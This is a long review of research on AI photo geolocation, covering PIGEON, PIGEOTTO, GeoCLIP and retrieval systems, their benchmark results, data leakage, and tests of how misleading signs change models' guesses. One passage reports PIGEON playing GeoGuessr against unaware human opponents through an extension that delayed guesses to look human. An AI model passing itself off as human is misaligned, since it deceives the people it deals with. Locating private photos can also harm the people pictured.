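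The first row is the best evidence here on the original CLIP model. If that version kept its encoder frozen, as the final system does, CLIP features with no geographic training were enough to place 93% of panoramas within 750 km and 36% within 25 km. The linear layer, the geocells and the reference photos still depended on located images. But in that case CLIP's features already contained most of what PIGEON needs, and adapting the encoder improved the system but wasn't required for it to work.

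PIGEON's features also contain information about climate and season. From the same panoramas, the system chose the right one of 28 climate zones for 75% of locations and the right month for 45%, where random guessing would get about 8% of months right. The model can therefore infer the season from a scene. The captions about months were meant to teach this, but the version without captions did equally well on months, so training it directly to predict the month was enough.

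### Matches against people

PIGEON also played GeoGuessr against people who did not know their opponent was a program. The team wrote a browser extension that took four screenshots in each round, sent them to PIGEON and placed its guess on the map. The extension could also wait a random time before guessing, to look more human. Over 458 matches of several rounds each, PIGEON had a smaller error than players at every level, including the Champion Division, which contains the top 0.01% of players.

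People could move around the scene for at least 15 seconds, whereas PIGEON saw only four fixed views. But PIGEON had the advantage of training on 100,000 locations from the same game. Although Haas and colleagues could not keep those locations out of live matches, only 1.8% of rounds took place within 100 metres of one, too few to explain the result. PIGEON's error was larger in the game than in the test on 5,000 locations because rounds get harder as a match goes on.

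The team then challenged Trevor Rainbolt, one of the best-known professional players, and PIGEON won all six games. Alberti told Brumfiel that other AI systems had played Rainbolt before but none had won. If the two were equally good, PIGEON would win all six games only about once in 64 attempts, so it was very probably the stronger player under those rules. It is unclear how much stronger it was, since even a system that wins 60% of its games has about a 5% chance of winning six in a row.

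PIGEON's opponents were much stronger than the well-travelled people PlaNet beat in 2016, which shows how much the field had advanced in seven years. Neither contest is a good guide to investigative work, where people can use maps, search engines and as much time as they need.

### PIGEOTTO: locating a single photo

Most photos that people want to locate are not panoramas, so Haas and colleagues built a second model, PIGEOTTO, for single images of any kind. It uses the same stages with different settings. They trained it on 4.2 million Flickr photos and about 341,000 Wikipedia pictures of landmarks, with no Street View images. Its captions cover the place, climate and driving side, but not the month or compass direction. It has 2,076 geocells, a τ of 65 km, and a longer list of 40 candidate cells for the final comparison. The longer list makes sense because a single picture of a meal or a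 beach could come from many more places than a street panorama.

The strongest earlier system in the comparison was GeoDecoder, also from 2023, which its developers trained on the same Flickr collection.

| Test set and system | 1 km | 25 km | 200 km | 750 km | 2,500 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IM2GPS3k: GeoDecoder | 12.8% | 33.5% | 45.9% | 61.0% | 76.1% |
| IM2GPS3k: PIGEOTTO | 11.3% | 36.7% | 53.8% | 72.4% | 85.3% |
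| GWS15k: GeoDecoder | 0.7% | 1.5% | 8.7% | 26.9% | 50.5% |
| GWS15k: PIGEOTTO | 0.7% | 9.2% | 31.2% | 65.7% | 85.1% |

On IM2GPS3k, PIGEOTTO had a median error of 147 km and was more accurate than the earlier systems at every radius except 1 km. It also outperformed StreetCLIP at every radius both papers report, by 14 percentage points at 25 km. PIGEOTTO could choose from 4.5 million photo locations, while StreetCLIP chose from a few thousand cities.

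The landmark pictures were not the main reason for the gains. Without them, PIGEOTTO had a median error of 164 km on IM2GPS3k and still beat GeoDecoder at every radius from 25 km upwards. Both systems had then trained on the same geotagged photos, so the difference must come mostly from the design, including the CLIP encoder and the 400 million captioned images it was trained on.

GWS15k, the set of Street View images, is the harder test. PIGEOTTO's median error there was 415 km, but it placed 65.7% of the images within 750 km, compared with 26.9% for GeoDecoder. Haas and colleagues conclude that PIGEOTTO was the first model to work well on unseen places. The size of the gap supports them, but the two systems may not have been tested on the same images, because the creators of GWS15k had not released theirs and the team rebuilt the set from the published description. A place also counted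 as unseen if no training photo came from within 100 metres, so it could be just around the corner from one.

PIGEOTTO's weak result was on the small IM2GPS set, where it placed 40.9% of photos within 25 km, compared with 50.2% for GeoDecoder. Haas and colleagues attribute this to the landmarks in the set, although few of its photos show one. The gap is 22 photos, so chance could explain part of it.

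Brumfiel tried the system on five of his own unpublished photos from a trip across the United States. It placed a picture from Yellowstone National Park within about 56 km and one of a San Francisco street within a few blocks. It placed a Wyoming photo in Colorado, more than 160 km away, and one of the Snake River Canyon in Idaho at a gorge in New Zealand. His article calls the system PIGEON, though PIGEOTTO is the version designed for single photos. Five photos prove little, but the range of errors fits the benchmark results, where about one guess in nine was within 1 km and one in seven was more than 2,500 km off.

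These scores were records when the papers came out, but newer systems have since beaten them. On IM2GPS3k, the best combination that Wei and colleagues tested in late 2026 placed 47.6% of photos within 25 km and 64.1% within 200 km, about 10 percentage points more than PIGEOTTO at each radius. *Pinpoint* (Chuzhoy, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also reports better results than earlier systems at every radius. Some later comparisons mix up the two Stanford models. *GeoSearch* (2026), for example, lists PIGEOTTO's scores under the name PIGEON, so readers could think the panorama system produced them.

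## How do other systems match a photo directly to coordinates?

PIGEON picks a geocell first and then a point inside it. *GeoCLIP* (Vivanco Cepeda, Nayak and Shah, 2023) matches photos to coordinates without geocells. It keeps CLIP's image encoder and replaces the text encoder with a location encoder, a network that turns a latitude and longitude into an embedding. Training brings the embeddings of a photo and its coordinates close together, so a photo of a street in Lima ends up near the embedding of Lima's coordinates. To locate a new photo, GeoCLIP compares it with a gallery of candidate coordinates and returns the best match.

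### Turning coordinates into an embedding

Raw coordinates are a poor input for a neural network. A degree of longitude is about 111 km wide at the equator but only 56 km at 60° north, so the same difference in longitude can correspond to very different distances. GeoCLIP therefore first projects each point onto an Equal Earth map, which preserves the relative areas of regions. A network with only two inputs also tends to learn functions that change slowly, so it gives neighbouring towns almost the same embedding.

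Random Fourier features address the second difficulty. For a point p on the map they are

γ(p) = [ cos(2πRp), sin(2πRp) ]

Each row of the matrix R holds two random numbers, drawn once from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and then left alone. A row lays a pattern of parallel waves across the map, and the features record where the point sits in each wave. A larger σ gives shorter waves. *GeoMetric*, which uses the same kind of features, gives the expected similarity of two points at a distance r on the map:

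similarity = exp(−2π²σ²r²)

GeoCLIP uses σ values of 1, 16 and 256. Its map runs from −1 to 1 from west to east, so one unit is roughly 17,000 km. The similarity falls to 37% at about 3,900 km for σ = 1, 240 km for σ = 16 and 15 km for σ = 256. GeoCLIP passes each set of features through a separate small network and adds the three outputs to get the location embedding.

### Training with coordinates in place of captions

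The image encoder is OpenAI's ViT-L/14, frozen, with two trainable layers on top. For photo i, with image embedding vᵢ and location embedding gᵢ, the loss is

Lᵢ = −log [ exp(vᵢ · gᵢ / t) / ( Σⱼ exp(vᵢ · gⱼ / t) + Σₖ exp(vᵢ · qₖ / t) ) ]

This is CLIP's loss with coordinates instead of captions, where t is a learned scale factor. The first sum runs over the 512 locations in the batch. The second runs over a queue of 4,096 locations from earlier batches, which serve as extra wrong answers. These take little computation, because the model can embed a coordinate without a photo.

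The tests on IM2GPS3k show what each part contributes. Every row keeps the parts above it.

| Location encoder | 1 km | 25 km | 200 km | 750 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw coordinates | 0.1% | 11.0% | 41.7% | 67.8% |
| + Equal Earth map | 0.2% | 17.1% | 45.6% | 68.8% |
| + Fourier features, σ = 16 | 5.4% | 32.0% | 49.4% | 68.4% |
| + queue | 9.8% | 33.1% | 49.3% | 69.1% |
| + all three scales | 14.1% | 34.5% | 50.7% | 69.7% |

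At 750 km, the crudest version of the location encoder is within two points of the best, so its design matters mainly at short range. CLIP's features probably supply most of what the system needs to find the right part of the world. Vivanco Cepeda and colleagues also tried training CLIP's own weights and got worse results, perhaps because the model forgot some of what it had learned from captions.

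### How the gallery limits precision

GeoCLIP can only return a point in its gallery. If the gallery is a square grid with points d km apart, any prediction for a photo taken at the center of a square will be off by at least d/√2 km.

| Spacing | Points needed for all land | Largest unavoidable error | Land within 1 km of a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km | 15,000 | 71 km | 0.03% |
| 12 km | 1 million | 8.5 km | 2.2% |
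| 1.4 km | 76 million | 1 km | 100% |

Vivanco Cepeda and colleagues tried a gallery of one million points spread evenly over land. Accuracy within 1 km fell from 14.1% to 0.02%, which is less than one photo in the test set. Accuracy within 25 km fell from 34.5% to 12.9%. The spacing between points cannot explain the second drop, because practically every place on land is within 9 km of a point in this gallery.

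The better explanation is that GeoCLIP's usual gallery gives a strong hint about where the test photos were taken. Its 100,000 coordinates come from the training photos, so it is dense in cities and tourist spots and nearly empty where nobody takes pictures. The test photos also come from Flickr, so they follow much the same pattern. Enlarging this gallery to a million points does not further improve accuracy at 1 km, which suggests that the remaining difficulty is choosing the right point.

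Knowing roughly where a photo was taken can shorten the list of candidate coordinates. GeoCLIP places 26.2% of photos within 1 km of the true location when the user already knows it to within 25 km, and 15.9% when the user knows it only to within 750 km.

Wei and colleagues built DIG, a system that needs no gallery. It starts from random noise and reshapes it in 50 steps into a location embedding that fits the photo. A second network then converts the embedding back into coordinates. For GeoCLIP's embeddings, this network alone recovers only 67.9% of test locations to within 1 km, because the embeddings contain such fine detail. One round of correction, which adjusts the coordinates so that the location encoder reproduces the embedding more closely, raises that to 99.1%. On OpenStreetView-5M, DIG placed 24.6% of photos in the right city, compared with 5.4% for an earlier model that generated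 coordinates directly and 19.9% for copying the location of the most similar photo by StreetCLIP's features.

### Making a map from words

GeoCLIP can also search for places by text, although its own training used no text. Its image encoder still contains the frozen CLIP model, whose image embeddings match those of CLIP's text encoder. A user can therefore put the text embedding of "desert" through the two layers that normally process a photo's embedding, compare the result with the embedding of every point in the gallery, and colour each point by its similarity. The resulting map highlights the world's deserts. Searching for "Niagara Falls" or "Colosseum, Rome" in the same way highlights the correct locations.

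The location encoder learned only from photos, so these maps suggest that CLIP's representations of text and images share much of the same geographic information. But Vivanco Cepeda and colleagues show only a handful of examples and give no accuracy figures for them, so readers can't tell how often the method fails.

### Searching first, then choosing

A search by similarity alone easily confuses places that look alike. *Img2Loc* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses CLIP to find the most similar photos among 4.7 million Flickr photos with known coordinates, then gives GPT-4V the new photo and the coordinates of those matches. The prompt also lists the coordinates of the least similar photos as places to rule out. Without any training, this method placed 45.1% of the IM2GPS3k photos within 25 km, about 11 points more than GeoCLIP. With LLaVA, a weaker chat model, the figure was only 23.4%,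 so much of the accuracy depends on GPT-4V.

In *Street-Level Geolocalization Using Multimodal Large Language Models and Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Bıçakçı, Shingleton and Basiri (2025) switched to chat models that run locally, to avoid paying for every query, and added 5.2 million street-view images to the database, which had lacked them. They also replaced CLIP with SigLIP, a similar encoder from Google that did better in their tests.

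Chuzhoy and colleagues do the second step in Pinpoint without a chat model, which makes the system faster and its answers repeatable. They also combine two kinds of photo that earlier systems usually kept apart. Flickr pictures look like the ones people post, while street-view pictures cover the map more densely. Pinpoint locates an ordinary photo as follows:

1. A frozen SigLIP2 encoder and some trained layers turn the photo into an embedding.
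2. A search through 4.1 million Flickr photos returns up to 12 candidates. Most of them have similar image embeddings. A few have coordinates whose embeddings fit the photo, or simply look similar to SigLIP2 without the trained layers.
3. For each candidate, Pinpoint fetches up to four street-view images from within 1 km and gives most weight to those that resemble the photo.
4. A small transformer, the reranker, scores each candidate on all this evidence. Pinpoint returns the coordinates of the winner.

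The third step imitates a person who has a guess and opens Google Street View to check it. It helps a little, as the tests on YFCC4k show:

| Version | Median error | 1 km | 25 km | 750 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 85 km | 33.0% | 44.4% | 71.8% |
| Without the street-view check | 96 km | 31.8% | 43.3% | 71.1% |
| With CLIP ViT-L/14 instead of SigLIP2 | 195 km | 28.4% | 38.9% | 66.3% |
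| Without the reranker | 263 km | 9.1% | 29.0% | 65.8% |
| With CLIP and without the reranker | 498 km | 7.7% | 22.3% | 57.0% |

The version without the reranker scores 24 points lower at 1 km, but the reranker accounts for only part of that gap, because this version also matches the photo only to coordinates and not to other photos. In a separate test on IM2GPS3k, matching to coordinates alone placed 8.7% of photos within 1 km, a simple weighted mix of image and coordinate similarity placed 17.2%, and the full system placed 20.5%. The weighted mix, which uses no reranker, therefore achieved roughly 70% of the full system's gain over coordinates alone.

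### Adding the web

Pinpoint's database has no photos of buildings that went up after its last update. To get around this, the system in *GeoSearch* runs a reverse image search with Google Lens. It passes text from the web pages it finds, along with coordinates from its own database, to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which proposes several locations. A CLIP encoder with extra trained layers finds similar photos in the database and measures how well each proposed location fits the picture.

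Web results are often irrelevant, so a filter determines whether to use them. It accepts the new answer if the photo and the web image share at least 50 matching details and at least half of those fit a single change of viewpoint. If that test fails, it still accepts the answer if the similarity between the photo and the proposed coordinates is at least 0.21. Otherwise it falls back on an older system such as GeoRanker, a chat model trained to rank candidates by distance.

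With GeoRanker as the fallback, GeoSearch placed 55.1% of IM2GPS3k photos within 25 km, compared with 36.5% for GeoRanker alone using the same street-view database. Removing the similarity threshold lowered accuracy at that radius by 6.8 points. Removing the check for matching details changed no result by more than 0.1 points, so the check is nearly redundant. Without the photo database, accuracy fell by 0.9 points at 25 km and by 4.4 at 750 km. Apparently the web pages supply the detail needed for precise placement, and the database prevents some of the larger errors.

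The gain may be overstated. *GeoSearch* keeps Flickr pictures out of its database to avoid overlap with the test photos, but those photos are public, so a web search may still return one of them next to a caption that names the place. The paper mentions no step to exclude such copies. The benefit is probably smaller for a photo that has never been online.

### Building distance into the embedding

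Some look-alikes are deliberate. Near-copies of one tower stand in Paris, Hangzhou and Shenzhen, and an encoder that goes by appearance will put all three close together. *GeoMetric* traces part of this problem to the location embeddings, because nothing in earlier designs guarantees that neighbouring coordinates stay close together. Its own location encoder combines three Fourier scales with 64 anchor points spread evenly over the globe, one for every 8 million km², an area slightly larger than Australia. Each anchor has a learned vector eₖ, and a place at distances dₖ from the anchors receives the mixture

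c = Σₖ wₖ eₖ, with wₖ = exp(−dₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ/τ)

The constant τ starts at 2,000 km and changes during training. With only two anchors, 1,000 km and 3,000 km away, the initial weights would be 73% and 27%. Neighbouring places therefore get almost the same mixture, while places on different continents get different ones.

Training matches photos, coordinates and captions that, much like StreetCLIP's, name the city, state and country. When it matches photos with coordinates, it does not count locations within 25 km of the right one as wrong. CLIP stays frozen. To locate a photo, the system compares it only with other photos, so the location encoder helps only through its effect on the layers above CLIP. An open chat model, Qwen3-VL-8B, then chooses coordinates using the ten best matches as evidence.

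Component tests without the chat model give a mixed picture of the central idea:

| Version | Median error, IM2GPS3k | Median error, YFCC4k |
|---|---|---|
| Full retrieval system | 186 km | 264 km |
| Without the 25 km rule and a similar one for captions | 191 km | 266 km |
| Without anchors | 200 km | 286 km |
| Without the three scales | 204 km | 306 km |
| Without captions | 235 km | 281 km |

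The anchors help on both sets, but on IM2GPS3k the place names help more than three times as much, which agrees with PIGEON's results on captions. The chat model adds about 5 points at 25 km. Without retrieved coordinates, it finds the right street only about half as often as retrieval alone, but is just as accurate at 750 km. It can evidently recognize countries without the retrieved photos but needs them to find more precise locations.

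### Geocells or a database?

Matching against a database of coordinates can in principle be more precise than classifying photos into geocells, which can be hundreds of kilometres wide, but the difference in practice is small. Vivanco Cepeda and colleagues trained a classifier on the same CLIP features as GeoCLIP, and it came within 0.2 points of GeoCLIP at 25 km and within about 3 at every other radius. At 750 km it scored 67.4%, compared with 69.7% for GeoCLIP and 61.0% for GeoDecoder, the best earlier classifier. Switching to CLIP therefore seems to have improved accuracy more than abandoning geocells did. PIGEON's refinement step combines classification with matching.

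Cells need far less storage than a gallery of photo embeddings. A layer that chooses among PIGEON's 2,203 cells takes less than 10 MB, while the 4.1 million photo embeddings in *GeoMetric*, at 512 numbers of four bytes each, take about 8.4 GB. That still fits on a laptop. An evenly spaced gallery fine enough for 1 km precision would need about 155 GB. Collecting located photos is likely to be a bigger obstacle than storing them.

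Dependence on those photos is a more serious weakness. Chuzhoy and colleagues found that 86% of the IM2GPS3k photos and 94% of the YFCC4k photos were taken within 1 km of a photo in the database. The share is 0.14% for OpenStreetView-5M, whose makers kept test and training photos at least 1 km apart.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Where or Who?* that 75% of the YFCC4k test photos come from photographers who also have pictures in the standard Flickr training collection. Pinpoint searches a version of that collection that contains 467 of the 4,536 test photos themselves. Chuzhoy and colleagues do not report removing these, so exact copies could account for up to 10 of Pinpoint's 33 points at 1 km. Jiang and colleagues also tested three other retrieval systems on two databases of the same size, both without the exact copies. The systems scored 9 to 13 points lower at 1 km when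 the database also left out the test photographers' other pictures.

Geocells have this problem too. Jiang and colleagues split OpenStreetView-5M so that no photographer appeared in both the training and test data, then compared a classifier, a retrieval method and a model that generates locations. Country accuracy fell by 27 to 39 points for all three, while removing as many photos at random lowered it by at most 1.2 points. Some of the drop may come from missing places, since excluding a photographer can remove every training photo of a district. But the two retrieval methods examined more closely also favoured the same photographer's pictures over others that were equally similar and equally far away, so recognising the photographer plays a part.

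Cells have an advantage where photos are scarce, because a classifier can pool all the photos in a cell, while a search relies on the nearest photo or point. On GWS15k, which includes many rarely photographed places, GeoCLIP put 45.7% of images within 750 km of their true locations, compared with 65.7% for PIGEOTTO. However, the test images may not have been the same, and the two systems differ in other ways.

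Aerial images can fill the gaps because they also cover places nobody has photographed from the ground. *Scaling Image Geo-Localization to Continent Level* (2025) combines features learned through a classification task with embeddings of aerial images, and can locate ground-level photos to within 100 m across Western Europe. The method has to match two very different views of the same place, and aerial images are of little help with indoor photos.

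## Which clues do these systems use, and do region neurons do the work?

Geolocation systems return a place without an explanation, so researchers work out which parts of a photo the answer depends on. Some draw heatmaps of the areas that contribute most. Others alter the photo and check whether the answer changes, which is better evidence.

### PIGEON's attention maps

Haas and colleagues published attribution maps for two Street View locations, one in Canada and one in New Zealand. Each map colours the parts of the image by how much they contribute to its match with the correct caption, such as "This photo is located in Canada". The highlighted areas included vegetation, road markings, utility posts and signs. Online GeoGuessr guides teach players to use the same clues, although nobody had trained the model specifically to use them.

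PIGEON plausibly uses these clues, but the maps are weak evidence because there are only two examples. A map drawn for the correct caption shows what fits "Canada", but the same spruce trees might fit "Finland" just as well. PIGEON also doesn't use captions when it guesses. A linear layer picks the geocell, so the maps explain how the adapted encoder matches an image to a sentence, and the guess may depend on something else.

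Heatmaps have general problems too. *Where To Look?* (2026) cites work showing that the parts of an image a model attends to can differ from the parts that matter for the task. *What's in an Earth Embedding?* (Betti, Ricke and colleagues, 2026) notes that Grad-CAM, another common way of drawing heatmaps, can highlight the background when applied to CLIP.

One way to check a heatmap is to compare the highlighted areas with other areas of similar size. *Object-Level Explanations for Image Geolocation Models* (2026) did this for a classifier that chooses among three countries, and the highlighted areas held more predictive information than random ones. For PIGEON, one could paint out the utility posts and see whether the predicted geocell changes, but Haas and colleagues report no such test.

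### Eight parts of Los Angeles

In *What Does CLIP Learn for Regional Geolocalization?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) altered the photos instead. They collected 9,085 Street View images from eight parts of Greater Los Angeles: Downtown, Pasadena, Beverly Hills, Santa Monica, Hollywood, Long Beach, Venice Beach and Koreatown. These places share a language, a climate and road rules, so clues that distinguish countries are of little use.

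The team used an OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 and compared three methods that keep the encoder frozen with three that adapt it. LoRA, one of the adaptation methods, trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The error in the table is the average distance from a photo to the centre of the area the model chose.

| Method | Encoder | Accuracy | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Frozen | 39.0% | 12.3 km |
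| Rescaled text scores | Frozen | 41.5% | 12.3 km |
| Linear probe | Frozen | 38.5% | 11.2 km |
| Training the last block | Adapted | 75.9% | 5.1 km |
| LoRA | Adapted | 78.4% | 4.2 km |
| Training the whole encoder | Adapted | 82.1% | 3.9 km |

Adaptation roughly doubled accuracy. The gain ranged from 7 percentage points in Venice Beach to 61 in Hollywood.

The linear probe did no better than zero-shot CLIP, although probes had clearly outperformed it on Country211. CLIP's features may contain little information that separates neighbouring districts, or this probe may have been too weak to extract it. Lee and colleagues warn against concluding that the information is absent.

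They also tested zero-shot CLIP with descriptions of each area's buildings, plants and streets that left out its name. Accuracy was 36.2%, almost as high as with the original sentences. When they assigned the descriptions to the wrong areas, accuracy fell to 11.2%. CLIP can therefore tell these areas apart about as well from descriptions of their appearance as from their names.

#### Removing one clue at a time

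To see what the models relied on, the team erased text, vehicles, vegetation or sky and filled the gaps from the surrounding pixels. They kept roads and buildings because erasing them would have changed the shape of the scene. The table shows how often the LoRA model then changed its answer.

| Removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Vegetation | 7.9% |
| Sky | 5.7% |
| Vehicles | 1.9% |
| Text | 1.8% |

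Vegetation and sky mattered most, but no single clue was decisive. Removing all the detected vegetation changed about 108 of 1,363 answers, though a changed answer is not necessarily wrong. The ranking is uncertain because trees and sky usually fill more of a picture than signs do, and filling a larger gap does more damage. The team also erased random areas of the same size for comparison, but says differences in area and mask quality still prevent a causal ranking.

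#### Blurring and scrambling

Two further tests removed fine detail. One reduced each photo to the outlines of its objects, and the other blurred it heavily.

| Model | Original | Outlines only | Blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 39.0% | 21.5% | 22.1% |
| LoRA | 78.4% | 32.1% | 42.0% |
| Whole encoder trained | 82.1% | 38.3% | 45.2% |

The adapted models got more of the altered photos right than zero-shot CLIP did, but they did not keep a larger share of their original accuracy. On outlines, zero-shot CLIP kept 55% of its accuracy and the fully trained model kept 47%. Adaptation therefore did not make the model less reliant on details beyond the coarse layout of a street.

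Finally, the team cut the photos into square blocks and shuffled the blocks. With 16-pixel blocks, the adapted models changed 43% to 46% of their answers, compared with 11% to 15% for the frozen methods. With 64-pixel blocks, which leave more of each object intact, the adapted models changed 17% to 36% and the frozen methods 5% to 6%.

Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that adaptation makes the model more sensitive to how a scene is arranged. That is reasonable, but shuffling also breaks up the objects. On Caltech101, a set of pictures of ordinary objects, shuffling blocks of 16 pixels cut zero-shot accuracy from 89.7% to 33.9%. A low rate of changed answers can also mislead, since a model that always answered "Long Beach" would have a rate of zero.

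#### How many of the test places were new?

The study's main limitation is overlap between the training and test images. Street View returned four images per location, facing different directions, and the team split the data by image. As a result, 755 of the 1,363 test images (55%) share their coordinates with a training image, and 1,086 (80%) lie within 50 metres of one. A model could learn to recognise a particular junction from another angle.

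The published accuracy doesn't rule this out. The fully trained model got about 1,119 test images right. If it had recognised all 1,086 images near a training location, it would have needed only 33 of the other 277, or 12%, to reach that total. Lee and colleagues do not report accuracy for the 277 separately. They also ran each method only once, in a single metropolitan area, so the accuracies of 76% to 82% describe performance near known places and are little evidence of performance on unfamiliar streets.

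### Memorised places and familiar cameras

The OpenStreetView-5M dataset makes this kind of memorisation harder because none of its 210,122 street-level test photos is within 1 km of a training photo. In *OpenStreetView-5M*, Astruc, Dufour and colleagues used the dataset to compare frozen encoders, each with a small network on top that predicts coordinates.

| Frozen encoder | Right country |
|---|---|
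| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 20.8% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, trained on the LAION-2B collection | 44.8% |
| DINOv2 ViT-L/14 (no captions) | 46.9% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI's version | 53.3% |
| StreetCLIP | 56.5% |

CLIP's features thus help identify a country even when the model's geolocation training included no photos of the same street. CLIP's original training data may include pictures of these places, but that would not easily explain results on ordinary roads around the world.

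Adaptation also helps in new places. Training the whole encoder of a smaller CLIP model raised country accuracy from 35.7% to 54.9%, and state or province accuracy from 7.0% to 19.1%. So memorisation may not explain all of the improvement in Los Angeles, although the overlap may have inflated that improvement.

In the benchmark, accuracy with frozen features also depended on the method used to read them. With OpenAI's ViT-L/14, the small network got the country right 53.3% of the time, while copying the location of the most similar training photo got 72.8%. The Los Angeles probe may also have missed information that another method could have found.

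Keeping training and test images 1 km apart does not remove clues from the camera setup. GeoGuessr players, for example, recognise Ghana by a piece of duct tape on the roof rack of Google's Street View car. To limit such shortcuts, Astruc and colleagues put each continuous series of images by one user entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. They acknowledge that the same vehicle may still appear in both sets on different days.

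CLIP is well suited to picking up such traces. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić et al., 2025) tested 47 encoders, including the 336-pixel CLIP ViT-L/14 that StreetCLIP and PIGEON build on. In that model, 70.0% of a photo's ten nearest neighbours came from the same type of camera (smartphone or not), compared with 54.1% in DINOv2.

Subject matter could explain some of this, because people may photograph different things with their phones. The team therefore hid the central 95% of each image and trained a linear classifier to name the camera's manufacturer, using different photographers for the training and test sets. Every encoder trained on captions got more than 20% right, and some got more than 30%, compared with 11% for guessing among the nine manufacturers.

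Ramos and colleagues did not test geolocation. But phone brands and Street View cameras differ between countries, so an encoder that captures which camera took a photo also captures a hint about where it was taken. Systems that search for similar photos are probably the most affected, because they rely directly on image similarity, which the camera influences. This clue can be accurate on a benchmark but useless for a photo taken with another phone or saved from a messaging app.

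### What happens when a sign lies

Written place names allow a cleaner test, because researchers can replace a sign without changing the rest of the street. Goh and colleagues showed that writing an object's name on a picture can override what CLIP recognises in it. This weakness is common among vision-language models. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a benchmark of 99 of them in which misleading text lowered accuracy by 26% on average.

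Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SIGNPOST-Bench*, brought this kind of test to geolocation. They took 5,111 photos with readable text and used an image editor to make four altered versions of each. Twenty general vision-language models from seven companies then guessed the coordinates. The score below is 100 for a perfect guess and 50 for one that is 139 km off:

score = 100 · exp(−0.005 · error in km)

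| Text in the photo | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original | 47.1 |
| Removed | 37.7 |
| Replaced with text that fits the region | 44.4 |
| Replaced with unrelated text | 30.7 |
| Replaced with a place name from another continent | 29.9 |

Models evidently use signs, since removing them lowers performance by 9 points and putting suitable ones back recovers most of the loss. In the Los Angeles study, removing text hardly mattered. The two studies used different models, but they also set different tasks. A sign's language can identify a country but does little to separate Hollywood from Pasadena.

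False place names raised the median error from 282 km to 1,347 km and the share of guesses more than 2,500 km off from 11.7% to 31.7%. For about a third of the photos, the false name matched a place on the map. For these photos, 6.5% to 20.1% of guesses, depending on the model, landed within 50 km of that place, so most guesses did not simply follow the sign.

Unrelated text did almost as much harm as a false place name. However, the team generated this text with instructions to use a different language or script, which can itself suggest a location. A Thai sign on a street in Texas, for example, is a strong clue to Thailand even if it doesn't name a place. The condition therefore doesn't separate the effect of misleading geographic clues from that of distraction.

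False signs lowered scores most on photos whose original text named a specific place. These photos had the highest original score (59.7), which fell by 42% when the sign was false, compared with 25% for photos that showed only global brands or generic warnings. More capable models were not always more resistant to false signs. Qwen3-VL-235B scored higher than the smaller Qwen3-VL-30B on the original photos (42.8 to 38.9) but lower on those with false place names (25.5 to 29.0).

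Warning the models about conflicts between the text and the scene did not reliably help. When Li and colleagues explicitly told two models to compare the two and watch for conflicts, the share of conflicts detected rose from 14.2% to 49.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash but fell from 32.8% to 19.3% for GPT-4o mini.

None of the twenty models is a dedicated CLIP-based geolocator. StreetCLIP, PIGEON and GeoCLIP are probably vulnerable too, because they start from an encoder that reads text and learned to link it with scenes. It is unclear how vulnerable they are, and PIGEON's extra training on Street View images may have changed how much it relies on signs.

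### The case that region neurons help

A region neuron responds to many of the clues in these experiments, including plants, buildings and written names. In the ResNet versions of CLIP, its activation also contributes directly to the zero-shot score for a country. The Australia neuron therefore very likely affects the score for Australia, but how much is an open question.

At least one geolocation system, *G^3* (2022), uses an encoder from this family. It combines frozen features from RN50x16 with clues from a GeoGuessr guidebook to name the country of a Street View image. Any region neurons in RN50x16 feed into those features, unchanged by further training. But adding CLIP's features to those from ISNs, an older geolocation network, raised the guidebook method's country accuracy only from 69.7% to 70.3%.

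CLIP's large lead on Country211 may be evidence that its region neurons help it recognise countries, but training on captions could explain both the lead and the neurons. Captions that name places may spread geographic knowledge through the whole network and, as a side effect, concentrate some of it in single neurons. The neurons would then be a sign of that knowledge, but most of it would be held elsewhere in the network.

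### The case against assuming it

The best-known CLIP-based systems, StreetCLIP, PIGEON and GeoCLIP, do not contain the neurons that Goh and colleagues described. They use vision transformers, where researchers have found geographic information in attention heads and in combinations of many units. Even CLIP's ResNet models could recognise San Francisco without a neuron for it.

StreetCLIP and PIGEON also trained the CLIP encoder further on Street View images. Such training can change features substantially, so findings about the original encoder's units may not apply to these systems. Astruc and colleagues adapted a CLIP encoder whose frozen features, when used to search for similar photos, had found the right country for 64.5% of test images. A search with the adapted features found it for only 54.9%, although the full system reached 68.0% with its own prediction layers.

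DINOv2 provides the most direct reason to doubt that geolocation depends on region neurons. It was trained without captions, and Stevens and colleagues failed to find a Brazil feature in it. Yet in the comparison of frozen encoders, it identified the right country slightly more often than the CLIP model trained on LAION-2B. An encoder can therefore support geolocation without any known unit for a country. OpenAI's CLIP did better than both, and either region units or training data might equally account for some of its advantage.

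Region-specific features also appear in networks that never process photos. Betti and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on three location encoders. In one, Climplicit, they found features for the Amazon rainforest, Australian deserts and archaeological sites in the Middle East. Another feature combined Middle Eastern wedding canopies with dance scenes. The method worked less well on GeoCLIP's location encoder, where the autoencoder recovered only about half to two thirds of the variation in the embeddings and the features were less tied to single regions. Because these results come from location encoders, they are not evidence that GeoCLIP's image encoder has region neurons.

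### The experiment that would settle it

A literature search found no study that silences region neurons or location heads in CLIP and then measures geolocation. In the closest experiment, Gandelsman and colleagues removed location-related heads and measured how well CLIP recognises birds.

Researchers already have tools for removing parts of a CLIP model and measuring the effect. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) extended the bird experiment to six vision models. In its CLIP model, removing selected components raised accuracy for land birds on water from 53.4% to 74.4% but lowered it for land birds on land from 94.8% to 85.7%. Removing information about the setting therefore lowers accuracy when the setting is a useful clue, as it always is in geolocation. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) silenced each of the 144 attention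 heads in a CLIP model in turn and measured how well the model matched images with text. Silencing some heads improved the results, so a test of geolocation should allow for gains as well as losses.

The obvious place to start is RN50x4, where Goh and colleagues documented the neurons. A convincing test would run as follows:

1. Choose the neurons for each country in advance, using photos, maps and written names that do not appear in the test.
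2. Measure country accuracy on photos from new places and new photographers, with and without visible text.
3. Replace the chosen neurons' activations with their averages over many photos, and measure again.
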